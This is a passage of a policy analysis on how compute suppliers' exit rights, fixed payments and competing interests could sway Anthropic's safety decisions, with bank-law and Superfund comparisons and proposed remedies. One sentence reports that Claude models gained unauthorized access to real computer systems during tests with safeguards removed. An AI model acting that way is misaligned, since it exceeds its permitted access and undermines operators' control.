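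A right to cut off a large part of Anthropic's compute immediately would be a serious risk for its shareholders. Anthropic would have had a strong reason to disclose such a right, so a separate clause granting it is somewhat less likely. Musk may have been describing how he would use the 90-day notice.

After March 2027 the difference will matter less, because SpaceX will be able to end either agreement for any reason, including a belief that Claude is dangerous. A harm clause would give SpaceX more power mainly if it applied during the fixed period or took effect without 90 days' notice. If SpaceX alone decided what counted as harm, the head of a rival AI business could punish a model release by calling it harmful.

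The investor Gene Munster told Fortune that the deal had an 80 percent chance of surviving two years. He said his doubt was more about Musk, who "can change his mind", than about the provision. His estimate predates the longer fixed periods, but his point about Musk still applies.

### Suppliers that invest or compete

A supplier that owns shares in a developer has a reason to protect it, because the shares lose value if the developer gets into trouble, but it may also gain from that trouble if it is a rival. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are both shareholders in developers and rivals to them. Anthropic warned investors that its cloud suppliers might favor their own models in pricing, placement or access to compute, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

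SpaceX competes with Anthropic and has no reported stake in it, but it may be a customer. Two business clients bring in about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, and The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that many people believe these clients are SpaceX and Microsoft. If so, SpaceX could reduce Anthropic's income as well as its compute.

### How supply could change a safety decision

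#### A supplier forbids or demands something

A supplier could refuse to host a model until outside experts had tested it, or threaten to withdraw capacity unless the developer released a model sooner. No case has come to light of a compute supplier dictating a developer's safety decision in either of these ways. The closest is Musk's public warning that Anthropic could lose its compute over its conduct, but nobody has reported that SpaceX acted on it.

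The warning appears to favor caution, because the prospect of losing Colossus would give Anthropic one more reason not to release a new model if it found that the model could help someone build a biological weapon. A supplier that resells the developer's models, as Amazon, Google and Microsoft do, is more likely to want a release on time. Microsoft's conduct as OpenAI's sole compute supplier affected OpenAI's sales, which suggests that the method can work, but the British authority made no finding about safety decisions.

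#### The developer anticipates a cutoff

A developer may change a decision because it expects the supplier to object, even if the supplier has said nothing. Anthropic has told investors that its business could suffer if suppliers "curtailed, repriced, or terminated" its compute, so its managers know about the risk. There is no public evidence that the risk has changed a safety decision.

Evidence that a compute supplier influenced a developer's safety decision would be hard to find if the supplier sent no message. An examiner would have to look at the developer's own records, such as a release plan that mentions how the supplier might react, or a board paper that compares release dates with the end of a contract.

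Anticipating a supplier's reaction could also affect what the developer tells the public. If a supplier threatens to leave after a harmful incident, the developer has reason both to prevent incidents and to keep quiet about them. Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors* reports Anthropic's disclosure that Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests for which the company had deliberately removed safeguards. The SpaceX lease did not prevent this disclosure, though a company selling shares has a legal duty to disclose serious risks.

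#### Fixed payments make a pause costly

Fixed payments are the best documented of the three, because the contracts exist and Anthropic has published the sums, but nobody has documented a safety decision that the payments changed.

The $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 comes to about $5.9 billion a month, slightly more than Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the third quarter. A developer that stopped working would save nothing under these contracts, whereas it would save the cost of the compute under a pay-as-you-go contract. Observer reports that 79 percent of Anthropic's revenue depends on usage, so its income could fall quickly while most of the compute bill stayed the same.

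How much a pause costs depends on what the developer pauses. Stopping a training run frees chips, and Anthropic could probably sell much of that capacity because its customers want more than it can serve. Delaying a finished model costs the extra revenue it would have brought in. Withdrawing a model that customers already use costs more. If Anthropic withdrew a model that brought in a third of its revenue and customers did not switch to another version of Claude, it would lose about $1.9 billion in a month at third-quarter rates.

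Anthropic could bear that for a while. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, and has since raised tens of billions more by listing its shares. But Infobae's figures imply that about $378 billion falls due between October 2027 and the end of 2030, some of it conditional, which averages $9.7 billion a month. Anthropic's revenue has to keep growing for it to meet those payments comfortably. It might be able to afford a pause that held back one quarter's growth, but a two-year pause would be much harder.

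Anthropic can pay part of its equipment leases by issuing up to $42 billion in convertible notes to Broadcom at 9 percent interest. UA.News reports that if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13 percent and Broadcom can convert the notes into shares at a 15 percent discount. On the full $42 billion, the higher rate would cost nearly $1.7 billion more a year. A pause that made Anthropic miss those conditions could therefore cost it money even if Broadcom did not object to the pause.

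These costs could help explain why Anthropic has kept releasing models. In September Amodei urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of A.I. models," and two months later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. The commentator thezvi concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. But competition explains the releases just as well, since a developer with no fixed payments could also lose customers to a rival that kept releasing models. The public evidence cannot show how much each contributed.

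Fixed payments can also encourage caution. Once a developer has paid for compute, using spare capacity for safety tests costs little extra. A developer with large bills also has more to lose from an accident that drives customers away. Lucas Wyland Walter, a technology entrepreneur, told Observer that unsafe or unreliable results can cost businesses heavily when they use AI for important decisions, which makes responsible development commercially valuable. That argument applies more to failures that customers would notice than to slow or hidden dangers to the public.

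### What limits a supplier's power

#### Other suppliers

Anthropic spreads its work across several kinds of chips partly to depend less on any one supplier, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. It is also developing a strategy called Anthropic Direct, in which it leases the chips and other companies provide the land, power and buildings. A cloud company that owns both the chips and the building can refuse service more easily than a landlord or a chip lessor can.

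If one of a developer's suppliers leaves, the developer has to cut its work unless the others have spare capacity. Having several suppliers also helps less if they depend on the same lenders or chip factories. Anthropic warned that some of its partners rely on outside financing, and that capacity could arrive late or not at all if the financing failed.

#### Contract remedies

A supplier that broke a non-cancelable contract could have to pay damages, which should deter casual threats. But a court case can take years, and damages would not restore the developer's compute in time for a planned safety test. An agreement to keep supplying compute during a dispute would protect safety work better. Anthropic's contractual protection against SpaceX will consist mostly of the 90 days.

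#### The supplier's need for revenue

An unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that SpaceX now makes more than half its money by renting compute to those two companies. Ending the Anthropic lease would therefore be expensive for Musk, unless he could quickly rent the machines to someone else or needed them for Grok. The larger cloud companies also depend on a few developers. OpenAI and Anthropic account for roughly half of the $2 trillion in unfilled orders at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, The Decoder reported.

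This dependence makes a cutoff less likely, but it gives suppliers a stronger motive to oppose a pause. Broadcom, for example, has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying for chips under a $63 billion leasing deal, and its liability could reach about $43 billion. Broadcom therefore has a strong reason to keep Anthropic supplied, and to worry if Anthropic decides to hold back its most profitable model.

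#### The developer's safety governance

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, updated in August, sets out how the company assesses dangerous capabilities and when it adds safeguards. A rule adopted before a model is ready is harder to relax than a judgment made in the week of the release, when a supplier or large customer may be waiting. But Anthropic told investors that it regularly makes judgment calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, so the policy does not settle every case.

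Who decides what to cut when compute is lost matters as much as the policy on cuts. A supplier that owns shares cannot outvote the founders or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but they could not use their votes to replace lost compute. Thezvi describes the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. An examiner could ask Anthropic's board which work it would cut first if SpaceX gave notice that it would stop supplying compute, and whether anyone outside the sales and compute teams has to approve cuts to safety testing.

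## Whether bank-law factors should decide who controls safety decisions

Even if an examiner knows how much power a compute supplier has, the law still needs a rule for when that power counts as control. No published proposal appears to apply a bank-style control test to compute supply. The closest is *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure*, by the policy analyst Vaithyanathan (2026). She counts eight deals between AI laboratories and large technology companies that competition authorities in four jurisdictions have reviewed since late 2023, and nearly all of them fell outside merger law. She considers extending merger law, or rules set in advance like the EU's Digital Markets Act, to cover dependence that builds up over time. She does not draft a test, and she accepts that a broad one would also catch ordinary investments. The arguments for and against borrowing the bank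 factors therefore have to come mostly from the bank rules and from other laws with similar problems.

### The case for the bank factors

Bank examiners can review votes, equity, directors, contract rights and business dealings together at any time. A merger authority usually needs a new deal before it can review the relationship. If a cloud company buys 6 percent of a laboratory's votes one year and becomes its main supplier three years later, the bank rules would cover the result even though neither step was remarkable at the time.

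However, the written presumptions combine an investor's ties less than this suggests. Most of them pair the investor's votes with one other tie. Suppose a cloud company has 9 percent of the votes, one director out of five, and a contract worth 9 percent of the laboratory's expenses. No presumption of control applies, and because the company has less than 10 percent of the votes, the Federal Reserve Board would start by presuming that it did not have control. The Board could still weigh the three ties together on the facts, but it expects to do so only rarely.

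Bank law also counts unused power toward control. This suits safety decisions because a developer may give way before a supplier makes any threat. A test that required a threat might also apply too late, since a developer cannot fully take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

Published control thresholds let companies plan. The Federal Reserve reported in 2020 that some commenters expected its clearer control rule to help banks raise capital faster. A young AI lab negotiating with a cloud investor could likewise see that a particular veto would count as control, and ask the investor to drop it before they signed.

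The rules on former owners are useful mainly for the idea that influence can outlast a shareholding. The two-year presumption would apply to few suppliers because, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Rebuttable presumptions of control of a company* (2021), it covers only a former owner that had 25 percent of the votes or chose most of the directors. A supplier whose power came from the laboratory's dependence on its chips would not have met that condition.

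### Objections, and how far they hold

The most obvious gap in the bank rules is that they count a company's trade with a bank only if the company also owns shares in it, so SpaceX's sales to Anthropic would not raise a presumption of control however large they became. But the rules presume that a company with a contract to manage a bank controls it, even if the company owns no shares, and a rule for AI developers could presume the same of a company that supplies a service the developer cannot replace.

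But dropping the share requirement without other changes would give the wrong results. In 2025, compute and infrastructure made up about 58 percent of Anthropic's operating expenses. If a laboratory with a similar budget bought equal amounts of compute from five suppliers, each would account for 11.6 percent of its expenses, and a 10 percent threshold would give it five controllers. With six suppliers, each would account for 9.7 percent, and the laboratory would have no controllers. A laboratory that bought all its compute from one company would have only one controller, even though it would be by far the most dependent of the three.

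One reply is that bank law already accepts that a company can have several controllers. If chips were so scarce that the laboratory could not replace any of its five suppliers within a year, each of them could do it serious harm. This reply is sound when suppliers are hard to replace, but a share of expenses does not measure that, so the better answer is to change the measure.

Fixed thresholds also encourage companies to stop just short of them. Vaithyanathan reports that advisory firms increasingly describe deal structure as a main tool for managing merger-control risk, and she doubts that a precise threshold can restrain deals built to avoid it. Avoidance sometimes serves the law's purpose, as when an investor gives up its veto over model releases to stay under a threshold. It is a problem when a company can stay under the threshold by giving up something that matters less, such as the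 last few shares held by a laboratory's main supplier.

Few of the duties that bank law puts on a controlling company suit a cloud company that controls an AI laboratory. Amazon's capital ratio has little to do with whether Claude is safe to release, and it would be absurd to make Amazon give up its retail business.

AI law could borrow the bank-law test for control without the consequences that bank law attaches to it, but the thresholds might then need to change too. Congress and the Federal Reserve Board set them low partly to keep commercial companies out of banking altogether. A low threshold does little harm if a finding of control only requires a supplier to disclose its contract, but it could lead suppliers to stop dealing with laboratories if the finding makes them liable for the laboratories' accidents.

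The objection that seems hardest to answer is that controlling a company in general differs from controlling one decision. An investor might choose a laboratory's finance chief and set its dividend policy without having any say in when models are ready. A supplier might be able to stop one release but have no influence over the laboratory's other decisions. Defenders of the bank factors can fairly answer that releasing a new model is a core business decision at a company whose main product is the model, so the two kinds of control will often go together. Delaware courts used to recognise control over a single transaction, which shows that judges can handle a narrower question.

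Bank regulators do not look only at control. The Federal Reserve wrote in 2020 that a relationship can raise concerns about a bank's safety whether or not it amounts to control, and that its thresholds for business relationships do not limit its power to act on those concerns. One of its examples is a contract that leaves the bank's managers free to decide but commits the bank to payments it cannot safely bear. Compute contracts raise a similar concern because their large fixed payments make a safety pause expensive.

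### A test based on the decision

A narrower test would start from the safety decision and have two parts. First, can the outsider forbid, order or set the timing of a decision to train, test, release, restrict or withdraw a model? Second, can it respond to such a decision by cutting off something the developer needs before the developer can replace it? An outsider would have power over the decision if either answer was yes, regardless of its shareholding.

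A supplier's right to stop supplying compute without giving a reason would count under the second part, because the supplier could use it to punish a release. A right to stop only if the developer failed to pay its bills would not count. The loss of compute would also have to be large enough to change what the developer did. A company that supplied 2 percent of a developer's compute could stop without affecting any release.

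The compute a laboratory would lose gives a rough measure of a supplier's threat to leave. Suppose a supplier provides 40 percent of a laboratory's compute and can leave on three months' notice, and the laboratory needs 12 months to replace it. If no replacement arrives sooner, the laboratory loses 40 percent of its compute for nine months, equal to 3.6 months of its total compute. With 12 months' notice, it would lose no compute.

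Environmental law has a test of this kind. The Superfund law makes the owners and operators of contaminated sites pay for the cleanup, and lenders worried that they would count as operators if they had a say in a borrower's business. In 1990 a federal appeals court suggested that a lender might be liable merely because it could influence how the borrower disposed of hazardous waste. Congress rejected that approach in 1996. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 9601. Definitions*, a lender is responsible if it exercises "decisionmaking control over the environmental compliance" of the site and so takes on responsibility for handling the waste, or if it runs the site much as a manager would. The definition excludes "merely having the capacity to influence, or the unexercised right to control".

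The Superfund rule is nearly the opposite of the bank rule, which makes sense given their consequences. Superfund liability can mean paying to clean up an entire site, so it would be harsh to impose it on a lender that had done nothing. Bank supervision aims to prevent trouble, so a regulator that waited until an owner had misused its power would act too late.

A test for safety decisions could consider both a supplier's power to interfere and its use of that power. If the supplier merely has the power, the law could require the companies to change their contract, for example by lengthening the notice period. If the supplier uses it to hurry a release, the law could make it share responsibility for any harm that follows. A finding that the supplier used its power would need much stronger evidence than a finding that it had the power.

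The test is less predictable than a list of percentages, mainly because replacement times change with the market. A supplier could gain power over a laboratory only because chips became scarce. The Federal Reserve Board wanted to avoid a similar problem when it refused to make its presumptions depend on what other shareholders did. A regulator could restore some certainty with fixed figures, for example by presuming that a supplier has power over a laboratory's decisions if it provides at least 20 percent of the laboratory's compute and can stop on less than 12 months' notice. Suppliers would probably respond by offering 12 months' notice, which would give laboratories the protection the rule was meant to provide.

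### Proof and confidentiality

Contracts will usually show who can end supply and how quickly. The time a laboratory needs to replace that supply is harder to establish, because a laboratory that wants protection may exaggerate the difficulty and a supplier that wants to keep its freedom may understate it.

The answer also depends on the type of work. According to the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Where Dependence Sits* (2026), training is hard to move because a laboratory designs its models, training software and use of particular chips to fit together. Moving the systems that answer customers' questions is somewhat easier. An examiner would therefore want separate estimates for training and serving customers. Recent delivery dates would help, as would a trial in which the laboratory moved some of its work to another supplier.

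An examiner would also need to know what the laboratory would cut if it lost compute. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic does not disclose how it decides which work gets compute. In a sample week in July, 6 percent of the compute it devoted to AI research and development went to safety, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. A company in that position could lose 40 percent of its machines and still run all its safety tests if its managers chose to protect them. A supplier's threat would therefore put pressure on the laboratory mainly through the revenue and research it stood to lose.

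Motive is the hardest thing to prove, because a supplier that cuts off a laboratory after a disputed release can say that it needed the chips. Regulators could borrow the use of presumptions from the bank rules. If a supplier reduced service within, say, 90 days of learning about a safety decision, a regulator could presume that the decision was the reason unless the supplier showed unpaid bills or a shortage that also affected its other customers. This would not help when a developer gave in before the supplier reduced service, which is one reason to settle the contract terms in advance.

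The evidence would be commercially sensitive, and some of the suppliers are rivals. Reuters reported that cloud companies can already see some of Anthropic's pricing and commercial terms. If a regulator published how long the laboratory would need to replace a supplier, every supplier would learn how much pressure it could withstand. It would be safer to give the full contracts to the regulator in confidence and publish only the notice periods and any right to interfere with releases.

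### Suppliers that press for more caution

A compute supplier might make a developer more careful by refusing to host a model until an outside laboratory had tested it for biological risks. If the supplier also had 5 percent of the votes, the bank rules would probably treat that requirement as a sign of control. The supplier might then drop the requirement to avoid being found in control, and the model would be released with fewer tests.

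The Superfund law lists things a lender can do without becoming responsible for a site. The lender can write environmental conditions into the loan, inspect the site, enforce the loan's terms and require the borrower to clean up a spill, as long as it does not take over management. Under a similar rule, a compute supplier could require a developer to follow its own published safety policy, commission outside tests and report serious incidents. The supplier would lose this protection if it began deciding which models were ready for release.

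Protecting any supplier that says it is being careful is risky because the supplier may be a rival, as SpaceX is to Anthropic. Delay is also not always the cautious choice, since a developer may need to release an update quickly to fix a flaw. A reasonable compromise would protect conditions that the supplier wrote in advance, based on an outside standard and applied to all similar customers. A supplier that discovered an immediate danger, such as someone using its machines to design a weapon, should still be able to stop that work at once and report it. It would not need to cut off the developer's other work.

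Suppliers often know too little to make these judgments. *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, describes how encryption and contract terms limit what a compute supplier can see of its customers' work. A supplier that acted on a rumour could easily stop the wrong project.

### Three invented cases

Suppose a laboratory spends 58 percent of its budget on compute, as Anthropic did in 2025, and needs 12 months to replace a large compute supplier. The laboratory and the three companies in the cases below are invented, and bank law would not apply to any of them.

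In the first case, a supplier provides 40 percent of the compute, owns no shares and can stop supplying the laboratory on 90 days' notice. Its sales come to about 23 percent of the laboratory's expenses, far above the highest threshold in the bank rules, but they do not count toward control because the supplier owns no shares. The Federal Reserve Board would presume that the supplier did not have control, although the Board could try to overcome that presumption by showing that the service was essential and hard to replace. Under the decision-based test, the supplier has power over safety decisions because it could leave the laboratory short of compute for nine months for any reason.

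In the second case, an investor has 9 percent of the votes and provides 30 percent of the compute on market terms. It has no director and no veto, and it can end its five-year contract only if the laboratory fails to pay or commits some other serious breach. The Board would presume control because the investor's sales make up about 17 percent of the laboratory's expenses. It would do the same for any laboratory with this arrangement that spent at least a third of its budget on compute. Under the decision-based test the investor has no power for now, because it could not cut supply in response to a release it disliked.

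The second result would change once less than 12 months remained on the contract, because the investor could then decline to renew and leave the laboratory without a replacement. An examiner who looked only at the signing of the contract would miss this. The laboratory could avoid the problem by negotiating the renewal at least a year before the contract ended.

The third case is a former investor that has sold all its shares but, under a transition contract, still runs the systems that monitor the laboratory's models for dangerous uses. It can withdraw the service on 60 days' notice, but the laboratory needs six months to build its own. The two-year presumption does not apply, because the former investor has no shares left. The Board might presume control under the rule on management contracts if the former investor had significant discretion over core policy, for example by deciding which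 uses were dangerous enough to require withdrawing a model. The Board probably would not presume control if the former investor only ran the software on the laboratory's instructions.

Now suppose the laboratory's safety policy forbids it to offer a model without monitoring. The former investor could then force the laboratory to take its models offline for about four months, so it has power under the decision-based test. It could also influence the laboratory less directly, by setting the software to raise fewer alarms. The laboratory would still make its own decisions about withdrawing models, but with worse information. The two questions in the test do not cover this, and a full version should probably add a third, about whether an outsider controls the evidence the developer relies on.

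The table is an illustration only. The decision-based test is not law, and its results depend on the assumed contract terms.

| Invented case | Bank test, by analogy | Decision-based test | What would change the second result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier of 40 percent of compute, no shares, 90 days' notice | Presumption of no control | Power over safety decisions | Notice of 12 months |
| Investor with 9 percent of votes and 30 percent of compute, five-year contract | Presumption of control, which the investor can rebut | No power until the last year of the contract | A right to leave at short notice |
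| Former investor, no shares, runs monitoring on 60 days' notice | Probably a presumption of no control | Power over safety decisions | Notice of six months, or a working replacement |

The tests disagree in all three cases, partly because of the terms chosen and partly because they measure different things. The investor in the second case could escape the presumption of control by selling down to 4.9 percent without making the laboratory any less dependent on it. The bank result is still informative about other decisions, since an investor with 9 percent of the votes and a large contract may well influence the laboratory's budget or its choice of chips.

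### Remedies that need no finding of control

A regulator could reduce suppliers' power without deciding that anyone controlled anyone else.

#### Disclosure

The developer could disclose which suppliers can leave, how quickly, on what grounds, and what the developer must pay if it stops using the compute. Banks already make similar disclosures. According to Shearman & Sterling's *Fintechs May Be Subject To The Bank Service Company Act* (2021), banks must notify their regulators of contracts with technology providers but need not tell the providers they have done so.

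*What Regulators Should Do About The AI Industry's Hidden Financial Loop* (Lee, 2026) instead proposes that the Securities and Exchange Commission require cloud companies to publish the share of their cloud revenue that comes from companies in which they hold shares, debt or convertible instruments. The aim is to show how much of the demand for compute the suppliers have funded themselves. The figure would also help an examiner judge whether a supplier could afford to cut a developer off, but it would not show whether the supplier has exit rights or vetoes.

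Anthropic's prospectus shows that a developer can publish some of these terms. Unlisted laboratories usually publish much less, so a disclosure rule for developers would probably have to come from AI law, not securities law. Disclosure also has limits, because a laboratory with no other source of compute may have to accept a bad term even if the regulator knows about it.

#### Minimum notice

A minimum notice period would address the first invented case most directly. The law could bar large suppliers from withdrawing from a developer on less than, say, 12 months' notice, except in cases of unpaid bills, illegal use or immediate danger. This would protect Anthropic more firmly than Musk's promise of an off-ramp. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* reports that the promise came with a warning that SpaceX might want the capacity back if compute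 became "super tight".

The minimum notice period should bind only the supplier. If both sides had to give 12 months' notice, a developer renting at the original SpaceX price would always owe at least $15 billion, four times as much as under a 90-day term. That would make a safety pause more expensive, which is the opposite of the rule's purpose. Even a one-sided rule might lead companies with idle machines to charge more, or to keep them idle, if they could not get them back quickly. Limiting the rule to suppliers that provide a large share of a developer's compute would still allow short-term rentals from others.

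#### Direct oversight of suppliers

When a bank outsources certain services, the Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets bank regulators supervise them as if the bank were performing them itself, as Cunningham (2024) explains in *The Limits of the Bank Service Company Act*. Regulators do not need to show that the service provider controls the bank or owns any of it.

The Act's record is mixed. Richards, a former Federal Reserve official, writes in *Time to Admit the Limits of the Bank Service Company Act* that examiners came to cover more than 200 technology companies after Congress strengthened the law in 1978. Formal action was rare. The agencies reached an agreement with the payment company First Data in 1999 over its preparations for the year 2000, and later one with the software company Jack Henry over its disaster planning. An audit published in 2023 found that reports could take up to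 six months to reach the banks that used a provider, and were often out of date by then.

Richards thinks regulators lack the expertise to examine sophisticated technology companies and should use the Act for narrow purposes, such as a 2021 rule that makes providers report serious computer security incidents. She also wants regulators to have clearer emergency powers, such as the power to take over a failing provider, which they lacked when the financial technology company Synapse collapsed. Cunningham thinks Congress should revise the Act's scope and enforcement powers. Senior risk managers at three global banks told Risk.net that American regulators should oversee cloud companies directly (*Banks call for direct oversight of cloud providers by US regulators*).

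The Act's approach is hard to apply to AI mainly because it extends supervision that already exists. Examiners regularly inspect banks, so inspecting the company that runs a bank's computers is a fairly small step. State AI laws mostly make developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents. No government examiner routinely inspects developers' safety work, so there is little supervision yet to extend to their suppliers. A narrow version could still be useful. A regulator could require large compute suppliers to report any plan to cut off a developer, and require whoever runs a developer's monitoring to keep it going through a dispute, which would help in the third invented case.

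Oversight rules should probably not require suppliers to monitor what developers do. *Compute Monitoring* warns that if a supplier monitored customers only because the government required it, American courts might treat the supplier as a government agent, subject to the constitutional limits on searches.

#### Separating cloud and AI businesses

Separating suppliers from conflicting businesses would change their motives. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) proposes federal legislation, with sample text, to require this separation for cloud companies, make them treat customers neutrally and make it easier to move data between them. Ramzanali notes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which all have such conflicts, together hold two-thirds of the cloud market. Vaithyanathan mentions related proposals to bar cloud companies from building foundation models (the large general-purpose models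 behind products such as ChatGPT) and chip designers from investing in AI developers.

These proposals are about competition and national security, but they would also affect safety decisions. A cloud company with no models of its own would have less reason to delay a developer's release or to treat a safety incident as an opportunity. If it also had no shares in the developer, it would have less reason to hurry a release. A neutrality rule would be a milder way to reduce these conflicts of interest. Bank law has a precedent in the U.S. Code, under which a bank service company, which banks own jointly, may not unreasonably discriminate against banks that have no stock in it.

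Separation would not make a developer less dependent on its supplier. An independent cloud company could still leave at short notice, and it would still want to sell as much compute as possible. Making data easier to move would shorten the time a developer needs to switch suppliers, though probably not by much for training, where chips and software matter more than data.

Separation could also reduce the supply of compute. Amazon and Google have put tens of billions of dollars into Anthropic, and a law that barred such investments would force laboratories to find the money elsewhere. A strict separation would also make SpaceX give up either renting out data centers or developing Grok, even though it has no reported stake in Anthropic. But Anthropic could rent Colossus 1 at short notice only because Musk's AI company had already built it for Grok.
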